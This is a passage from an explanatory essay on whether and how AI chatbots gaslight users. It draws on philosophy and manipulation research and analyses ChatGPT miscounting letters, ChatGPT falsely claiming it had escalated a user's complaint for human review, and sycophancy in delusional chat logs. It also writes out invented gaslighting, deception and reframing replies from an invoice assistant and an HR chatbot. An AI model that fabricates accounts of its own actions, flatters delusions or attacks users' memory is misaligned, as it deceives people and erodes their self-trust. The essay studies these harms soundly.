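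The revision does not exclude people who are honestly wrong. Suppose the companion has faulty colour vision, which neither of them knows about, and sees the yellow vase as blue. If she trusts him, he meets all four conditions. Abramson would not call him a gaslighter, and she seems right if calling someone that accuses them of a wrong. Kirk-Giannini's verdict makes more sense if the word mainly describes what happens to the hearer. He says that people can gaslight without meaning to, and he warns people to be careful for this reason.

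In an earlier draft of his paper, Hill suggested dropping the condition about the speaker's knowledge, along with the word "basic", and accepting that gaslighting is much more common than anyone thought. He compared this to finding out that each sip of coffee from a copper mug somehow kills a distant child, so that people would have to admit they kill far more often than they had believed. But without the condition about knowledge, the doctors who correctly diagnose Alzheimer's disease would be gaslighting their patient, and the word "gaslighting" would no longer separate abuse from good medicine. Hill left the proposal out of the published version.

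Manne, by contrast, holds that nobody can gaslight a person out of a belief that the person was not entitled to hold, such as a conspiracy theory. The working definition is partly consistent with her view, since it requires the self-doubt to be unwarranted. Barnes (2023), in *Trust, Distrust, and 'Medical Gaslighting'*, considers the concept hard to adjudicate and easy to over-apply, and prefers to analyse contested testimony with a theory of trust.

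### The "seventeen" video

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video, posted on 13 September 2026 by a content creator known as Husk, of a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. Husk asked how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". ChatGPT answered three, then spelled the word aloud with all four e's and again gave the total as three. It kept repeating the number as Husk objected. After Husk had pointed to the four e's in its own spelling for about the fifth time, ChatGPT said "Alright" and fell silent. Husk asked if that meant it agreed, and it replied, "No, it's still three."

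Kirk-Giannini's first condition is that the speaker intentionally tells the hearer something. ChatGPT gave a number in answer to a question, which can count as intentional for now.

Next, the claim has to challenge the hearer's competence. How strongly it does so depends on how carefully Husk has counted. Suppose a competent adult miscounts nine letters 2 per cent of the time, and an adult who cannot count reliably does so half the time. Starting again from a 1 per cent chance of incompetence, one miscount would raise it to 20 per cent and two separate miscounts would raise it to 86 per cent. The second figure is too high if the same slip caused both. So "it's three" is a mild correction at first, but by the end of the video, after Husk has recounted and heard the word spelled out, it is a strong challenge, similar to the claim about the vase.

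The condition about the speaker's knowledge is easy. There are four e's, so nobody can know that there are three.

The last condition is not met, because Husk gave ChatGPT's word no weight, corrected it every time, and never showed any doubt about the number. On Kirk-Giannini's account, ChatGPT therefore did not gaslight Husk. The working definition gives the same result, because a chatbot's insistence gives someone a reason for self-doubt only if they have some grounds to think the chatbot counts well. Landymore's headline is only that ChatGPT "tries" to gaslight, which requires an aim but does not require Husk to be taken in. ChatGPT told Husk that the number was wrong but never that Husk could not count, and nothing Landymore quotes shows such an aim.

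It told Husk that it was running on GPT-6, which it called "pretty much" the smartest model available. That claim might have made another listener trust it. An OpenAI employee later explained that voice mode uses an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to more powerful models but had not done so here.

Suppose the listener is a woman who already worries about her memory. She has relied on the voice mode for months, has found it accurate, and believes she is talking to GPT-6. She counts four e's, but ChatGPT tells her there are three, and it repeats this after she counts again. She has to decide whether she can no longer count nine letters or the assistant she depends on is unreliable. If ChatGPT's answers count as intentional, this case meets all of Kirk-Giannini's conditions, although ChatGPT has said exactly what it said to Husk.

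A young child might trust the voice even more, but it is less clear whether this would be gaslighting. Six-year-olds often miscount, so a mistake about "seventeen" is poor evidence that a child lacks any competence normal for that age. Kirk-Giannini's conditions also require the child to see what the mistake implies about their own abilities. The child would more likely learn something false about spelling. If this happened with word after word, and the child stopped trusting their own counting, it would look much more like gaslighting.

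Bella's dilemma is also harsher than a typical user's, because she risks her marriage by disbelieving Jack. Most people who decide that a chatbot cannot count letters lose very little, and they can check the count themselves. Someone who depends on the chatbot for company or work has more to lose.

### What a model could intend or believe

Whether ChatGPT can intentionally tell anyone anything is a separate dispute. Connolly, in *Conversations with Chatbots*, argues that the way engineers build chatbots gives no good reason to credit them with intentions, beliefs or knowledge. He thinks next-word prediction explains their output, so there is no more need to attribute intentions to them than to an equation. If he is right, no chatbot meets Kirk-Giannini's condition about communication, so ChatGPT has not gaslit even the woman who worries about her memory.

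Connolly limits his claim to the level of design. He accepts that chatbots converse well enough to challenge theories that explain conversation by what speakers believe and intend. He also concedes that his argument may beg the question against people who think the human mind is a kind of computation. A full account of Gregory's brain cells would not mention intentions either, even though he has them.

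Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, give a more favourable answer. They say that to have beliefs and desires, a system needs both internal states that represent the world and stable tendencies to act on them. They find strong evidence for representation. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a language model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. A separate program could then work out from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

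The evidence about action is more mixed. Coding agents, models that write and test software over many steps, make plans and revise them when something fails, which is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and goals. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that the goals come from the user's instructions, that an agent may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that small changes in wording can greatly alter its behaviour. They conclude that the question is still open.

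The "seventeen" video shows how hard it is to settle a particular case. According to one theory Goldstein and Levinstein discuss, a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. A belief that "seventeen" has three e's would explain why ChatGPT kept giving that total, but not why it spelled the word correctly each time. They also suggest that a model's varied behaviour might come from one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, but that goal would have led ChatGPT to give in.

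Kirk-Giannini's account requires much less of a gaslighter than Abramson's or Bagnoli's. A model would have to be able to intend something like answering a question, but it wouldn't have to want to be beyond challenge or to dominate anyone. For practical purposes, his condition about communication could mean only that the system presents something to the user as true, rather than quoting it or writing it into a story. A reader can usually tell this from a transcript.

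The condition about knowledge would then need a similar change. It exempts people who correct others about something they know. If models have no beliefs, they know nothing, so the condition would never exempt them, and a chatbot that correctly told a trusting user that "seventeen" has four e's could count as gaslighting her. A better test would be whether the claim is true and came from a reliable method, such as a program that counts letters.

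The relevant intention might also belong to whoever deploys the model. Suppose a company's system prompt tells a customer service chatbot to deny having promised a refund, and to suggest that the customer has misremembered. People at the company clearly have an aim, whether or not the model does. The chatbot's role would be a little like that of Nancy, the maid in the 1944 film. Bagnoli says that Nancy's hostility confirms Gregory's story in Paula's eyes, even though Nancy may herself have been deceived about Paula.

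This idea works for denials that someone ordered, but not for the "seventeen" video, since it is hard to see why anyone at OpenAI would want the voice mode to miscount letters. OpenAI did, however, decide when the voice mode should hand over to a stronger model. When Husk asked why an objection from the user did not trigger the handover, the employee called it a "good point". That suggests a design flaw, and a company can be responsible for such a flaw without having intended the result. Manne would go further, because she thinks gaslighting can be purely structural, with no individual behind it, a view Abramson rejects.

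ChatGPT's answers could also be called bullshit, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to the truth. Unlike a bullshitter, a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it. Kirk-Giannini uses the term for a milder version of Hill's story, in which the peers tell Paula only that her statistics must have gone wrong somewhere this time. The term suits the video well because ChatGPT gave the same total whatever the spelling showed, and it named the wrong model when it described itself.

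Indifference may be the wrong word for a system that perhaps cares about nothing, and it does not describe everything such systems produce. Goldstein and Levinstein note that the first stage of training rewards plausible text and does not directly reward truth. They add that representing the world accurately is often a good way to predict text, and that later training adds other rewards. An observer can still check whether a particular answer changes when the evidence does.

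Calling an answer bullshit also does not rule out gaslighting, because bullshit concerns how the speaker treats the truth, while gaslighting concerns what the hearer is given reason to doubt. Kirk-Giannini's milder story falls short of gaslighting because the peers' challenge to Paula is weak, not because they are indifferent to the truth. An answer can be both when the challenge is strong and the hearer trusts the speaker, as with the woman who worries about her memory.

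## How gaslighting differs from persuasion, deception and flattery

People sometimes accuse a chatbot of gaslighting when it has argued with them, lied to them or flattered them. These kinds of influence do different damage, and people recover from them in different ways. They are easy to confuse because the same sentence, such as "I think you have the date wrong", can be part of an honest argument, a lie or an attack on someone's memory.

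### How Google DeepMind's researchers define the terms

El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, set out a scheme that researchers at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, still use. It treats persuasion as any influence on a belief or action that the person could in theory resist. This leaves out coercion, such as a threat of violence. Rational persuasion is the kind that works through relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. The other kind is manipulation. A model's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

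1. It is likely to shape, reinforce or change what the user does, believes or prefers.
2. It does this by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
3. It is likely to degrade the user's decision-making.

In this scheme, deception is manipulation that instils false beliefs, and all manipulation is a form of persuasion. In everyday English, however, people usually contrast persuading someone with tricking them, and some philosophers also use "persuasion" only for rational persuasion.

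*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same nesting but changes the wording. It describes manipulation as deliberately getting around a person's capacity to reason, and deception as deliberately causing false beliefs. The 2024 definition of manipulative output, by contrast, depends only on the output's likely effects. If a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot deceive anyone in the 2026 sense, even if it produces falsehoods, but its output can still be manipulative in the 2024 sense.

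El-Sayed and colleagues were aware of this problem. In a footnote, they mention a stricter account, which counts speakers as deceiving only if they state a falsehood with malicious intent, and not if they sincerely believe it or state it without premeditation or ill will. They use a simpler sense, in which successfully passing off something false as true is enough. A reader can apply this sense to a transcript without knowing what, if anything, the model meant.

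Both papers classify gaslighting as manipulation. The 2024 paper lists it among manipulative strategies such as threats and scapegoating, and puts deception under a separate heading. The 2026 paper places it under "doubt in user's perception", which covers questioning a person's perspective, capabilities or recollection of events. Another category, "doubt in environment", covers trying to make someone distrust the news, institutions or the people around them. The distinction is useful because someone can distrust the news and still trust their own memory.

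However, the description of "doubt in user's perception" has no condition about evidence. Read literally, it includes a model that correctly tells a user she has misread a date. The working definition excludes that case, because her self-doubt would be warranted.

### Manipulation as trickery

The philosopher Robert Noggle compares several theories of manipulation in *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026). In his example, Irving wants Tonya to do one thing, but she plans to do another. Irving could charm her, nag her or make her feel guilty. He could also make her doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice, which Noggle calls gaslighting.

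Noggle's own theory, first published in 1996, treats manipulation as a kind of trickery. Beliefs, desires and emotions each have standards. A belief should be true, for example, and guilt should be in proportion to what someone did. A manipulator tries to make another person's state of mind fall short of these standards. Deception leaves the target with a false belief, and a guilt trip leaves them with excessive guilt. Gaslighting leaves them with a faulty view of how reliable their own judgement is. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk calls this the most influential theory of manipulation.

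Noggle and the DeepMind researchers agree that deception is one of several kinds of manipulation. They disagree about persuasion, which Noggle contrasts with manipulation. His theory also better explains what gaslighting has in common with the other tactics, which is that each puts something faulty into the target's mind.

Philosophers disagree about whose standard determines what is faulty. In Noggle's 1996 version, it is the manipulator's own, so Irving manipulates Tonya only if he thinks her judgement is better than he suggests. Others, such as Jason Hanna, use an objective standard. A chatbot may have no view of anyone's judgement, in which case only the objective standard can apply to it.

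The trickery account does not easily cover nagging and peer pressure. A teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, yet many people would call this manipulative. Noggle accepts in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that trickery and pressure each describe only some of the clear cases. Gaslighters use pressure too, as Abramson's golfer shows, but Spear's reply to Abramson also applies here: pressure alone may make Tonya give in without making her doubt herself. Trickery better describes how she comes to doubt herself.

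### What gaslighting attacks

Rational persuasion gives a person evidence and leaves them to weigh it. According to Akbulut and colleagues, it succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. Deception supplies false evidence and usually relies on the victim reasoning well. For example, someone buying a car with a wound-back mileage counter reasons correctly that low mileage means little wear. Gaslighting changes how much a person trusts their own conclusions.

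This affects how easily people recover. When the car buyer learns about the counter, he can correct one number and work out the rest himself. A gaslit person would have to find the error using the memory or judgement that she has stopped trusting. Even proof may not be enough, as with Anna and the photograph.

Gaslighting can largely be understood as deception about a particular subject, the victim's own reliability. If someone causes her to believe falsely that her memory is unreliable, they have deceived her, and on Noggle's account gaslighting and deception are close relatives. But deception about this subject affects many other beliefs. A shopkeeper can defraud a customer by mislabelling one parcel or by tampering with the scales, but tampering with the scales also falsifies every later sale. Beliefs about one's own reliability have a similarly wide effect because they determine how much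 weight other evidence gets.

Gaslighting can also work by making someone less sure of a true belief, without giving them a definite false one, as happened to some partners in the Sydney experiment.

### One invoice, four replies

In this invented example, an accounts assistant built on a language model tells a bookkeeper on Monday that an invoice is due on 3 May. The invoice really says 13 May. By Thursday the assistant can no longer see Monday's conversation and has only its own note of it, which gives the date as 13 May. It mentions that date, and the bookkeeper objects that it told her 3 May. She is right about what it said, and it is now right about the invoice. It could reply in at least four ways:

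- Honest disagreement: "My note from Monday says 13 May, so I don't think I told you 3 May. But I can't see the conversation itself, and the note could be wrong."
- Rational persuasion: "The invoice says 13 May next to 'payment due', and I've attached it. If I told you 3 May, I made a mistake."
- Deception: "It was 3 May on Monday. The supplier has since moved it to 13 May." The supplier has done no such thing.
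- Gaslighting: "I never told you 3 May. You often mix up dates, so you shouldn't rely on your memory for deadlines." The assistant has no record of her mixing up any dates.

| Reply | What it targets | Evidence offered | What happens when she checks | What she is left doubting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest disagreement | Her memory of one remark | A note, with its limits stated | Monday's conversation shows that she was right | Her memory or the note, until she checks |
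| Rational persuasion | Her belief about the due date | The invoice | The invoice confirms 13 May | The earlier date |
| Deception | Her belief about why the dates differ | An invented change by the supplier | The invoice says 13 May, so the lie survives until she rings the supplier | Nothing at first, then the assistant |
| Gaslighting | Her memory for dates in general | A flat denial and an invented history of mistakes | The invoice seems to confirm her confusion, and only Monday's conversation clears her | Herself |

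Both replies dispute her memory, and both are wrong about what the assistant said on Monday. In the honest reply, the assistant says where its information comes from and how it could be mistaken, so she has no more reason to doubt herself than the note justifies. The assistant in the gaslighting reply gives her no way to weigh the denial and then draws a conclusion about her mind. Most of the harm is in that reply's second sentence, because competent people often confuse dates, and "I never told you 3 May" alone would be only a weak challenge by Kirk-Giannini's standard.

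If she checks only the invoice, the gaslighting gets worse. She finds that the assistant is right about the due date, and may well therefore believe its false claim about her memory too.

She will also pay on the correct day. El-Sayed and colleagues would say that the reply has done "process harm", meaning that it influenced her in a way that damaged her ability to decide for herself, but no "outcome harm" so far. Rational persuasion can cause outcome harm without process harm. In their example, a good argument persuades someone to give a child a nutritious meal, without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

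### Mixed cases

The same speaker can persuade and manipulate in one conversation. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound research on exercise but also shames the client about their body. A long chat with a model can be mixed in the same way, so it makes more sense to classify individual replies than the whole conversation.

Gaslighting often uses lies, as when Gregory takes Paula's brooch and tells her she has lost it. If he had told her that a thief took it, the lie would have been just as false and hidden the same act, but Paula would have gone on trusting her memory and started locking the door. His actual lie is gaslighting because it blames her memory. The two dishonest replies about the invoice differ in the same way, since one blames the supplier and the other blames the bookkeeper.

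Gaslighting can also consist entirely of true statements. Suppose the assistant answers the bookkeeper by reminding her that she missed a tax deadline in January, sent a client the wrong file last week and has been sleeping badly. All of this is true, and she told the assistant about it herself. But most people could supply a similar list. If 90 per cent of people with a good memory have such lapses, and 99 per cent of people with a poor one do, the list should raise her estimate that her memory is poor from, say, 10 per cent to 11 per cent. If the assistant offers the list as a reason to dismiss what she remembers about Monday, it implies that the list is much stronger evidence than it is. This may still be deception in the broad sense of causing a false belief, so gaslighting and deception overlap here as well.

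Sometimes, though, a person's memory really is wrong, and persuading them honestly means telling them so. If Monday's conversation showed 13 May, the assistant could quote it and tell the bookkeeper that she had misread or misremembered the date. If she had confused five dates in a month and the assistant could show her each mistake, it could reasonably suggest that she stop relying on memory for deadlines. This would lower her self-trust as much as the gaslighting reply does, but it would not be gaslighting because she would have good reason to trust her memory less, as with the diagnosis in Spear's Alzheimer's example.

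Cases where the person cannot examine the evidence are harder to classify. El-Sayed and colleagues say that arguments in a language or jargon the audience cannot understand are manipulation disguised as rational persuasion. For example, the assistant might send the bookkeeper two pages of server logs and say they prove that she never received the date. Even if the logs are genuine, she has to take the assistant's word for what they mean, and she may blame herself for not understanding them. Whether this is gaslighting depends on whether the logs show what the assistant says they do. If they do, the assistant has corrected her badly but has not gaslit her.

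### Allan Brooks's complaint

Over nearly a month in 2025, ChatGPT encouraged a user named Allan Brooks to believe that the fate of the world depended on him and that he had found critical weaknesses in the internet. With Brooks's permission, Adler (2025) analysed the transcripts, which run to more than a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. Near the end, Brooks realised that the beliefs were false and told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know.

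ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". Brooks asked whether this was true. ChatGPT said that his distress had automatically triggered a flag and that it had also raised one manually. When he asked for an update a few hours later, it told him that several critical flags were in place and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a serious incident. It had made all of this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review or see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation.

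This is deception in El-Sayed and colleagues' simpler sense, because ChatGPT presented false statements about its own abilities as true. It is less clearly deception under the 2026 wording, because someone would have to show that ChatGPT did it deliberately.

The case for calling it gaslighting rests on the repetition. Brooks's suspicion was correct, and ChatGPT's answers gave him reason to give it up. But the suspicion was about what a piece of software can do. Plenty of sensible people would get that wrong, so a mistake about it would be little evidence of poor judgement. In the exchanges that Adler quotes, ChatGPT never told Brooks that he had misremembered something or was too upset to think clearly. This would be much closer to gaslighting if ChatGPT had dismissed his doubts as a symptom of his distress, especially as he had just discovered how badly he had been misled.

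Brooks also continued to trust himself enough to write to OpenAI's support team, which sent him instructions for changing the name ChatGPT calls him. When he protested, he received a general message about chatbots making mistakes. The message neither addressed nor disputed his account of what had happened, so it is better described as dismissive than as gaslighting.

Deception can still damage self-trust later. Someone who finds out that they believed a lie for a month may doubt their judgement next time. Some of that doubt is reasonable, because they have learned how they can be misled. It becomes excessive if they forget how much false evidence they were given, or that they eventually recognised the deception.

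### Flattery that feeds delusions

In the weeks before Brooks's complaint, ChatGPT had influenced him differently, by making him more confident in his ideas. El-Sayed and colleagues list flattery and sycophancy as ways of building trust and rapport. They rate these as less risky than manipulative strategies such as gaslighting. Even so, the results have been severe for some users.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) studied 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly harmed them psychologically, one of whom died by suicide. Their logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers drew up 28 categories of message and had a language model search the logs for each.

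Averaged across participants, 65 per cent of the chatbots' messages praised or encouraged the user, and 37.5 per cent described the user or their ideas as having grand significance. One chatbot compared a user to Einstein after he came to believe he had invented a way to travel faster than light. The paper puts the overall rate of sycophancy at more than 70 per cent of chatbot messages in one place and more than 80 per cent in another.

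The figure for praise is fairly reliable, but the one for grand significance is probably too high. When people checked a sample, most of them agreed with the model's label for 15 of the 18 messages marked as praise, but for only 4 of the 13 marked as grand significance. If the second ratio held throughout the logs, the true rate of grand significance would be closer to 12 per cent, but 13 messages are too few to be confident of that.

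The model also labelled 2.7 per cent of chatbot messages as explaining away evidence against the story that the user and chatbot had built up. This category is the closest to gaslighting, but its figure is the least reliable of the three. In the sample of 20 messages used to check it, neither the model, at its final setting, nor a majority of the human coders accepted any message as an example, so the check could not show whether the messages the model labelled elsewhere were labelled correctly.

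After a test of one user's idea failed, the chatbot told him that this did not make the idea wrong, because they were still in "Phase 1 of physical verification". This reframing protected his faith in his own judgement, whereas a gaslighter would have used the failure to undermine it.

Another participant showed the chatbot articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against its claims about AI sentience. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something that others had tried to suppress. This is what Akbulut and colleagues call "doubt in environment". The user stops trusting other people, including friends who might have corrected the story. Survivors of gaslighting describe a similar isolation, but they also lost confidence in themselves.

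Flattery and gaslighting can therefore both separate someone from reality and leave them dependent on one source, but flattery raises their self-confidence and gaslighting lowers it. They can also occur in the same reply. Suppose a user begins to suspect, correctly, that his supposed discovery is worthless, and the chatbot tells him that this is only fear clouding his judgement. The reply praises the discovery and discredits the judgement that would have led him to abandon it. This meets the working definition of gaslighting, however kind it sounds.

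Flattery might also make gaslighting easier by building trust, as love-bombing seems to. Moore and colleagues cannot say how often either happens, because none of their 28 categories covers messages that make users doubt their own memory or judgement. One participant wrote, "I don't know what to believe with you anymore," but this was doubt about the chatbot, which had given inconsistent answers about what it could access.

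The study has no comparison group of unharmed users, so it cannot show that flattery caused the delusions. Moore was careful about this when he told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" delusional spirals.

### Where EU law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation by AI systems, but its line does not follow the distinction between deception and gaslighting. El-Sayed and colleagues quote the main test from a 2023 draft of Article 5, and the Act that the EU adopted in 2024 kept it almost unchanged. The test has four parts:

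1. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. The person takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to others.

As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the significant-harm condition also applies to the Act's ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities.

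The gaslighting reply about the invoice would almost certainly be lawful under this test because, although the bookkeeper may doubt her memory, she still pays the right amount on the right day. The result would be different if a chatbot attacked a patient's memory in the same way, wrongly convincing her that she had forgotten to take her heart tablets, and she made the dangerous decision to take a second dose.

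Brooks's case is harder to classify. ChatGPT's false promise to escalate his complaint seems to have delayed his message to OpenAI by some hours, which would be difficult to call significant harm. The month of delusion before it is a stronger candidate, as Brooks told OpenAI that it had a severe psychological impact on him. But someone would have to show that the system used "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive techniques, which again raises the disputed question of what a chatbot can intend. The second part of the test is easier to meet, because an effect on behaviour is enough even if nobody intended it.

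Akbulut and colleagues deliberately measure manipulation that falls short of the Act's threshold, partly because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on volunteers. They also argue that small harms to individuals may add up to a large harm to society. For example, an assistant that wrongly told a million people they had misremembered something might do little harm to any one of them. Article 5 mentions harm to groups, but many slight losses of confidence probably would not together count as significant harm.

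## How denial, reframing and self-doubt work in text

A chatbot that only writes text can contradict people, reinterpret what they say and tell them what is wrong with them. It cannot hide a brooch or plant a watch in a handbag, as Gregory does, but most of what he does once the objects have gone missing is the same kind of talk.

### Six moves in one dispute

*A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* (2026), a method for finding privacy risks in AI systems, describes a hypothetical HR chatbot that tells an employee their holiday is approved and later denies saying so. In an invented version of the story, Maya asks for a week off in August. The chatbot approves it and she books flights. The approval then disappears from the HR system, and she asks the chatbot why. It could respond in any of six ways, each inviting a different conclusion about her.

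A chatbot could deny an event. Maya writes, "I sent in the leave form on Monday," and it replies, "You didn't send in a form on Monday." She may conclude that she only meant to send it. The denial is believable because the chatbot can see the HR system and she can't. If she had written that her manager shouted at her in a meeting, she could dismiss a denial much more easily, because the chatbot would have no information of its own about the meeting. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a test of manipulation by chatbots, calls denying an event "fact denial". The category includes milder wording that suggests the user misremembered or exaggerated.

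A chatbot could deny or misdescribe what it said. Suppose Maya writes, "You told me the week was approved." If the chatbot replies, "I never said that," she can believe it only by thinking she imagined a message. If it replies, "I said the week was available," she only has to think she read a message carelessly, which everyone does sometimes. The second reply is a weaker challenge in Kirk-Giannini's sense, but she is probably more likely to accept it.

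The model could question Maya's memory in general. She writes, "I remember the message clearly," and it replies, "People under this much pressure often remember conversations that never took place." This casts doubt on everything she remembers from a busy month. The US National Domestic Violence Hotline's guide *What is Gaslighting?* calls this "countering" and gives the example "You're wrong, you never remember things correctly." The guide applies the term only when the victim remembers the events accurately.

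The chatbot could dismiss Maya's reaction as excessive. She writes, "I've lost £600 on flights," and it replies, "It's one week's holiday. Most people wouldn't get this upset." The reply doesn't dispute the facts, but it gives her a reason to distrust her sense of proportion. A friend who knows Maya's finances might fairly tell her she is overreacting, but the chatbot has no basis for judging what £600 means to her or how most people would feel.

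The HR system could treat Maya's complaint as a symptom. She writes, "I'd like to make a complaint," and it replies, "You mentioned that you've been sleeping badly. I think this is exhaustion talking." Her complaint now looks like evidence about her health instead of the system, and if she protests again, she may seem even more exhausted. This is more dangerous when the complaint is about a threat to the person's safety. *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests language models as counsellors, includes a scale for how severe gaslighting is. Reinterpreting a client's experience in a way that encourages self-doubt gets a low score. The highest score is for dismissing a client's perception of abuse or danger so that the client is less able to protect themselves.

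Finally, it could claim to know her real motives. Maya writes, "I only want the week you promised me," and it replies, "I think this is really about your resentment of your manager." This suggests that she doesn't know her own mind. She can hardly disprove the claim, because people are supposed to be unaware of their hidden motives, and an angry denial may look like confirmation. *Can a Large Language Model Be a Gaslighter?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar reply from a real model. When a user had begun to doubt her reasons for a creative hobby, Llama 2 suggested "unresolved issues and unconscious motivations". But the researchers had given it a conversation that already contained gaslighting, so the example shows that the model would continue in that style, but not that it would start gaslighting on its own.

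### Why proof may only change the accusation

In all six replies, the chatbot avoids the obvious step of looking up Monday's conversation. Stark (2019), in *Gaslighting, Misogyny, and Psychological Oppression*, calls this "sidestepping", which means dodging evidence that would show the gaslighter is wrong. She pairs it with "displacing", or attributing the other person's judgement to some defect in them. The replies about Maya's memory, reaction, sleep and motives all do this.

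In Stark's main examples, a woman accuses a man of harming her, and he responds by alleging a defect in her. Stark argues that which defect he alleges depends on how hard the accusation is to deny. While the facts are in doubt, he can say she is confused or lying. If witnesses have settled the facts, he can call her humourless. If the harm is obvious too, he can say she brought it on herself, and if even that is implausible, he can blame her for complaining at all.

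Suppose Maya finds a screenshot of the approval. The chatbot can no longer plausibly say "I never said that," but it can still say that most people wouldn't get this upset, or that she is really angry with her manager. Proof may therefore shift the argument to her character rather than end it. This is an inference from human cases, but it fits one result in *CogManip*, where the model judge never scored fact denial in simulated conversations but did score subtler reframing. However, Yue and colleagues suggest safety training is the reason for that result, and they did not test the effect of records.

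Stark also requires that the gaslighter's own claim be unjustified. In her example, Robin accuses her friend Norm of being late, and he denies it because a software bug has put the wrong time in one of their calendars. Norm has evidence for his denial, so he isn't gaslighting her. Even if he adds that Robin is neurotic and full of anger towards men, Stark thinks the remark is objectionable but still not gaslighting.

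The working definition leads to a different answer, because a calendar entry gives Robin no reason to think she is neurotic. The difference matters for chatbots, which often rely on records that may be faulty. If a software fault has deleted Maya's approval, the chatbot can honestly say, "I have no record of it," but the missing record does not support the further claim that she is too exhausted to remember properly. On Stark's account neither statement gaslights her, but under the working definition the second does.

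### Gaslighting about words

Maya's argument about whether the chatbot said "approved" or "available" is a dispute about language. McDonald's *Communicative Gaslighting* (2024) names such cases in its title. A communicative gaslighter intentionally misrepresents what an utterance was, meant or did, in a way that tends to undermine the other person's confidence in their ability to use or understand language.

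One of her examples is from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Lolita*. Charlotte finds a diary in which Humbert describes his desire for her young daughter. He tells her that she is hallucinating and that the diary is a draft of a novel, in which her name and her daughter's appear by chance. Charlotte has read the words herself, so Humbert disputes her understanding of them.

McDonald borrows three properties of an utterance from the philosopher J. L. Austin: what the words mean, what the speaker is doing with them (such as promising, ordering or joking) and what effect they have. Someone can misrepresent any of these, whether the words are their own or the other person's. The table applies the scheme to Maya's dispute, with invented replies.

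| What the chatbot misrepresents | About its own words | About Maya's words |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | "'Approved' only means that I've received your request." | "Your message didn't make any sense." |
| What the speaker was doing | "That was a suggestion, not a decision." | "You weren't making a complaint. You were letting off steam." |
| Effect | "You'd have booked those flights whatever I said." | "I found the fault myself. Your message had nothing to do with it." |

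The model's replies about its own words give Maya reason to doubt how well she reads, and its replies about her words, how well she expresses herself.

McDonald gives a public example of the second row. At a news conference in 2016, Donald Trump said he hoped Russia could find Hillary Clinton's 30,000 missing emails. He later said he had been joking and that this was apparent "to any objective observer", which implied that anyone who had taken him seriously was bad at recognising jokes.

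This kind of gaslighting can happen through words alone, and a transcript offers limited protection against it. If Maya scrolls up and finds "I've approved that week," the chatbot can't credibly deny the wording, but it can still claim it was only making a suggestion.

Some philosophers hold that an utterance counts as an order only if the hearer recognises it as one, which seems to help the gaslighter. If a boss gives an order and later convinces an employee that it was a request, the employee no longer recognises an order, so perhaps there wasn't one. McDonald replies that the employee did recognise it at the time, and that later persuasion cannot change what the boss intended then. The point about intention may not apply to a chatbot, which may have had none. The point about recognition still applies, because Maya took "I've approved that week" as a decision when she read it, as nearly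 any employee would.

McDonald's definition excludes honest mistakes because the gaslighter must misrepresent something on purpose, although they needn't be trying to cause self-doubt. So if the chatbot says "I never said that" because Monday's conversation has dropped out of its context window, it has not gaslit Maya in McDonald's sense. A system without intentions could never gaslight anyone in this sense. McDonald accepts that there may be other kinds of gaslighting, with a different moral character. Her categories are still useful for describing how a reply affects its reader.

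McDonald also describes a wider harm. Words work because people expect others to use them in the same way, and someone who says "I promise" and then denies having taken on any commitment weakens that expectation. She worries most about public figures because so many people hear them. A popular chatbot might have a similar reach. If "approved" regularly turned out to mean nothing, employees would sensibly learn to ignore it and would lose a useful word, although they would be distrusting the chatbot rather than themselves.

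### Taking away the word for what happened

Besides first-order gaslighting, Podosky describes a second-order kind, which makes people doubt their concepts. McDonald illustrates the difference using the example of a woman who reports sexual harassment. A first-order gaslighter might tell her that the contact was an accident, without challenging her idea of harassment. A second-order gaslighter says, "That's not sexual harassment. It's so trivial," accepting her account of the event but challenging her understanding of the word.

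Suppose Maya tells a chatbot that her manager bullies her by shouting at her in meetings. If the chatbot replies, "He was only raising his voice because the line was bad," it disputes one incident. If it replies, "Shouting isn't bullying, it's just management," it disputes her idea of what bullying is, which affects every incident she has called bullying and every later one. But people can be wrong about a concept. If someone regards all criticism as bullying, a chatbot that fairly explains the mistake is not gaslighting them.

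Podosky names three wrongs that second-order gaslighting can do:

- Metalinguistic deprivation means shutting someone out of the conversation about what a word should mean, often by means of a stereotype. Li and colleagues give the example "You women are hysterical." A chatbot might tell Maya that anxious people are poor judges of what counts as bullying.
- Conceptual obscuration means that someone loses their grip on an idea that made sense of their experience. Without the idea of bullying, Maya has only a string of unpleasant meetings.
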